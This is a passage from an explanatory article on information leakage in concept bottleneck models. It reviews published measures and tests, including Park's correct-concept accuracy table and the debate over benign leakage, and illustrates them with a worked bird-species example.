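With four species and one concept, this measure gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Now add the concept "black crown", and suppose only the first of the four species has a black crown. The true concepts already separate the two yellow-winged species, so the measure falls to zero, while the CTL of "yellow wing" stays at 0.25. Which measure is more useful depends on the question. All the information that *f* uses is now on the concept list, but the map still attributes a difference in the crown to "yellow wing".

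On CUB with species-level labels, the measure by Makonnen and colleagues is zero whatever the scores contain, because the true concepts already identify every species.

To test their estimator, they constructed scores with a controlled amount of leakage instead of training a CBM. Some of the input features determined the true concepts, and an adjustable number of the others influenced both the scores and the label. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the leakage fell across 30 levels. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true amount of information, so a small positive estimate from a real model may also be noise.

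To measure leakage, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest, which should matter least. They predict the label from the first concept, then the first two, and so on, once using the true values and once using the model's scores. They record the gap in F₁, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, wherever the model's scores do better, then average the gaps and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

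Suppose a black crown perfectly separates our first two species, while both have a yellow wing. A classifier might reach an F₁ of 0.5 from the true value of "yellow wing" alone, and 0.95 from its score. With both concepts, it reaches 1 whether it uses true values or scores. The gaps are 0.45 and 0, which average 0.225. The largest possible average is 0.25, so the leakage score is 0.225/0.25 = 0.9.

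Debole and colleagues applied this and other tests to CBMs that learn their concepts from vision-language models instead of human annotations. These models often predicted labels correctly from low-quality concepts, and concept accuracy did not correlate strongly with concept quality.

None of these three measures uses the model's own *f*, so they show what the scores contain but not whether *f* uses it. If an independently trained *f* gave "yellow wing" a weight of 2 instead of 100, the gap of 0.06 would change the logit by only 0.12.

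### A label-free model loses accuracy with correct concepts

In November 2026, Park tested *f* directly by measuring each model's accuracy twice, once using its own concept predictions and once using the correct concepts. Because the label-free CBM has continuous activations, Park replaced each one with its average over training images that had the same label, apparently the "present" or "absent" label for that concept. Using the correct concepts raised accuracy for the latent class, hard and stochastic CBMs but sharply lowered it for the label-free CBM.

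The same thing happened when Park revealed the correct concepts one at a time in random order. The last column gives the average accuracy over the whole sequence, from no concepts revealed to all of them.

| Data | Model | None revealed | 10 revealed | 50 revealed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% | 66.5% |
| | Hard CBM | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
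| | Latent class CBM | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% | 58.1% |
| | Hard CBM | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| | Latent class CBM | 65.5% | 65.9% | 67.5% | 68.3% |

Park concludes that the label-free model leaks strongly because its *f* uses class information in the continuous activations. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because an activation can also indicate how clearly an image shows a concept, and reducing it to two values discards that legitimate information. Park's test with shuffled concept labels, in which the label-free model still reached 65.3% on CIFAR-100, is stronger evidence of leakage.

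### Whether leakage is a fault

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from how CBMs are trained. The concept loss trains each score to predict its concept, but nothing penalises the score for carrying other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the training objective.

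Their minimal CBM adds the missing penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, training pulls each score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would hide a gap of 0.06. The penalty also makes a concept map easier to read, because all present concepts have roughly the same score, so differences between their bars come from *f*. With a linear *f*, gradient times input is also about half the size of every flip effect, as in the −1/+1 coding of the goldfinch example.

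*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy. With only 22 concepts on CUB, an independently trained CBM classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part *c̄ⱼ* that a correction changes and a remainder *Rⱼ*. *R* stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −*j* means all concepts except *j*.

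- Sufficiency: *I*(*y*; *R* | *c*) ≈ *I*(*y*; *x* | *c*). The remainders hold everything the input *x* reveals about the label beyond the true concepts.
- Localization: *I*(*y*; *c̄ⱼ* | *Rⱼ*, *ĉ*₋ⱼ) ≈ *I*(*y*; *cⱼ* | *c*₋ⱼ). The part that a correction changes is as informative about the label as the true concept is.

To encourage both, the hybrid model is trained with an extra loss, the label loss computed after correcting every concept. Its *f* was linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare its weights with those of the independent model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

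With the extra loss, a leaky model's map can rank the named concepts much as a model without leakage does, even if those concepts don't explain most of the prediction. For example, five named weights of 1 add up to 5, but 500 unnamed weights of 0.05 would add up to 25, and none of them would appear among the top five. The hybrid's gain of 26 percentage points must come largely from information that no named concept carries. The map should therefore show the side channel's total contribution next to the named bars.

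The proof by Verghese and colleagues shows that the conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga also treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome depends on how *f* uses the information.

Where the extra information is stored matters more for reading a map than whether it exists. A side channel can have its own bar, and it stays in place when a concept is corrected, but the yellow-wing score combines the concept and the extra information in one number. With a linear *f*, we can split the score's contribution of 97 into 100 for "yes" and −3 for the remainder. The second species' contribution of 91 splits into 100 and −9. The concept's part is the same for both birds, so the difference between their contributions comes entirely from the remainder. Correcting the score to 1 removes that remainder.

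### Checks that a gradient map cannot replace

Three tests change the scores and rerun *f*. The table applies them to the yellow-wing model, with equal numbers of photographs of the two species.

| Change | First species' score | Second species' score | Logit differences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.91 | 3 and −3 | 100% |
| Round to 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 and 6 | 50% |
| Swap in the true concept | 1 | 1 | 6 and 6 | 50% |
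| Average over photographs with the same concept label | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 and 0 | 50% (a tie) |

Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 needs no annotations, so a user can do it for any single prediction. If rounding changes the predicted label, the prediction depended on more than the yes-or-no answers. The extra information may be harmless, since a score of 0.6 can reflect uncertainty about the concept. Rounding leaves *g*'s mistakes in place, so it misses leaks through systematic errors.

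Swapping in the true concepts removes those errors as well as the leaked information. Removing the errors raises accuracy and removing the leaked information lowers it, so the two effects can cancel. Parisini and colleagues therefore regard a drop in accuracy as good evidence of leakage but don't regard good accuracy as proof that there is none. The test is especially likely to miss leakage on CUB, where the true concepts identify the species. It also helps to train a new *f* on the true concepts. If even a flexible one does badly, the concept list is incomplete, and a soft model can gain accuracy by leaking.

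Averaging avoids a weakness of the other two tests. The yellow-wing model never received a score of 1 in training, so that value could have caused part of its failure. The average of 0.94 is within the range *f* was trained on. For models that take logits, averages also provide natural values for "yes" and "no".

Averages can also show which bars to distrust. For each concept, we can take the photographs in which it is truly present and compare its average score across species. A gap between two species may have a cause other than leakage, for example if one of them usually hides its wings. If *f* is linear, multiplying the gap by the gradient of the logit difference gives the gap's contribution to that difference. For "yellow wing" the result is 100 × 0.06 = 6, the entire logit difference between the two birds.
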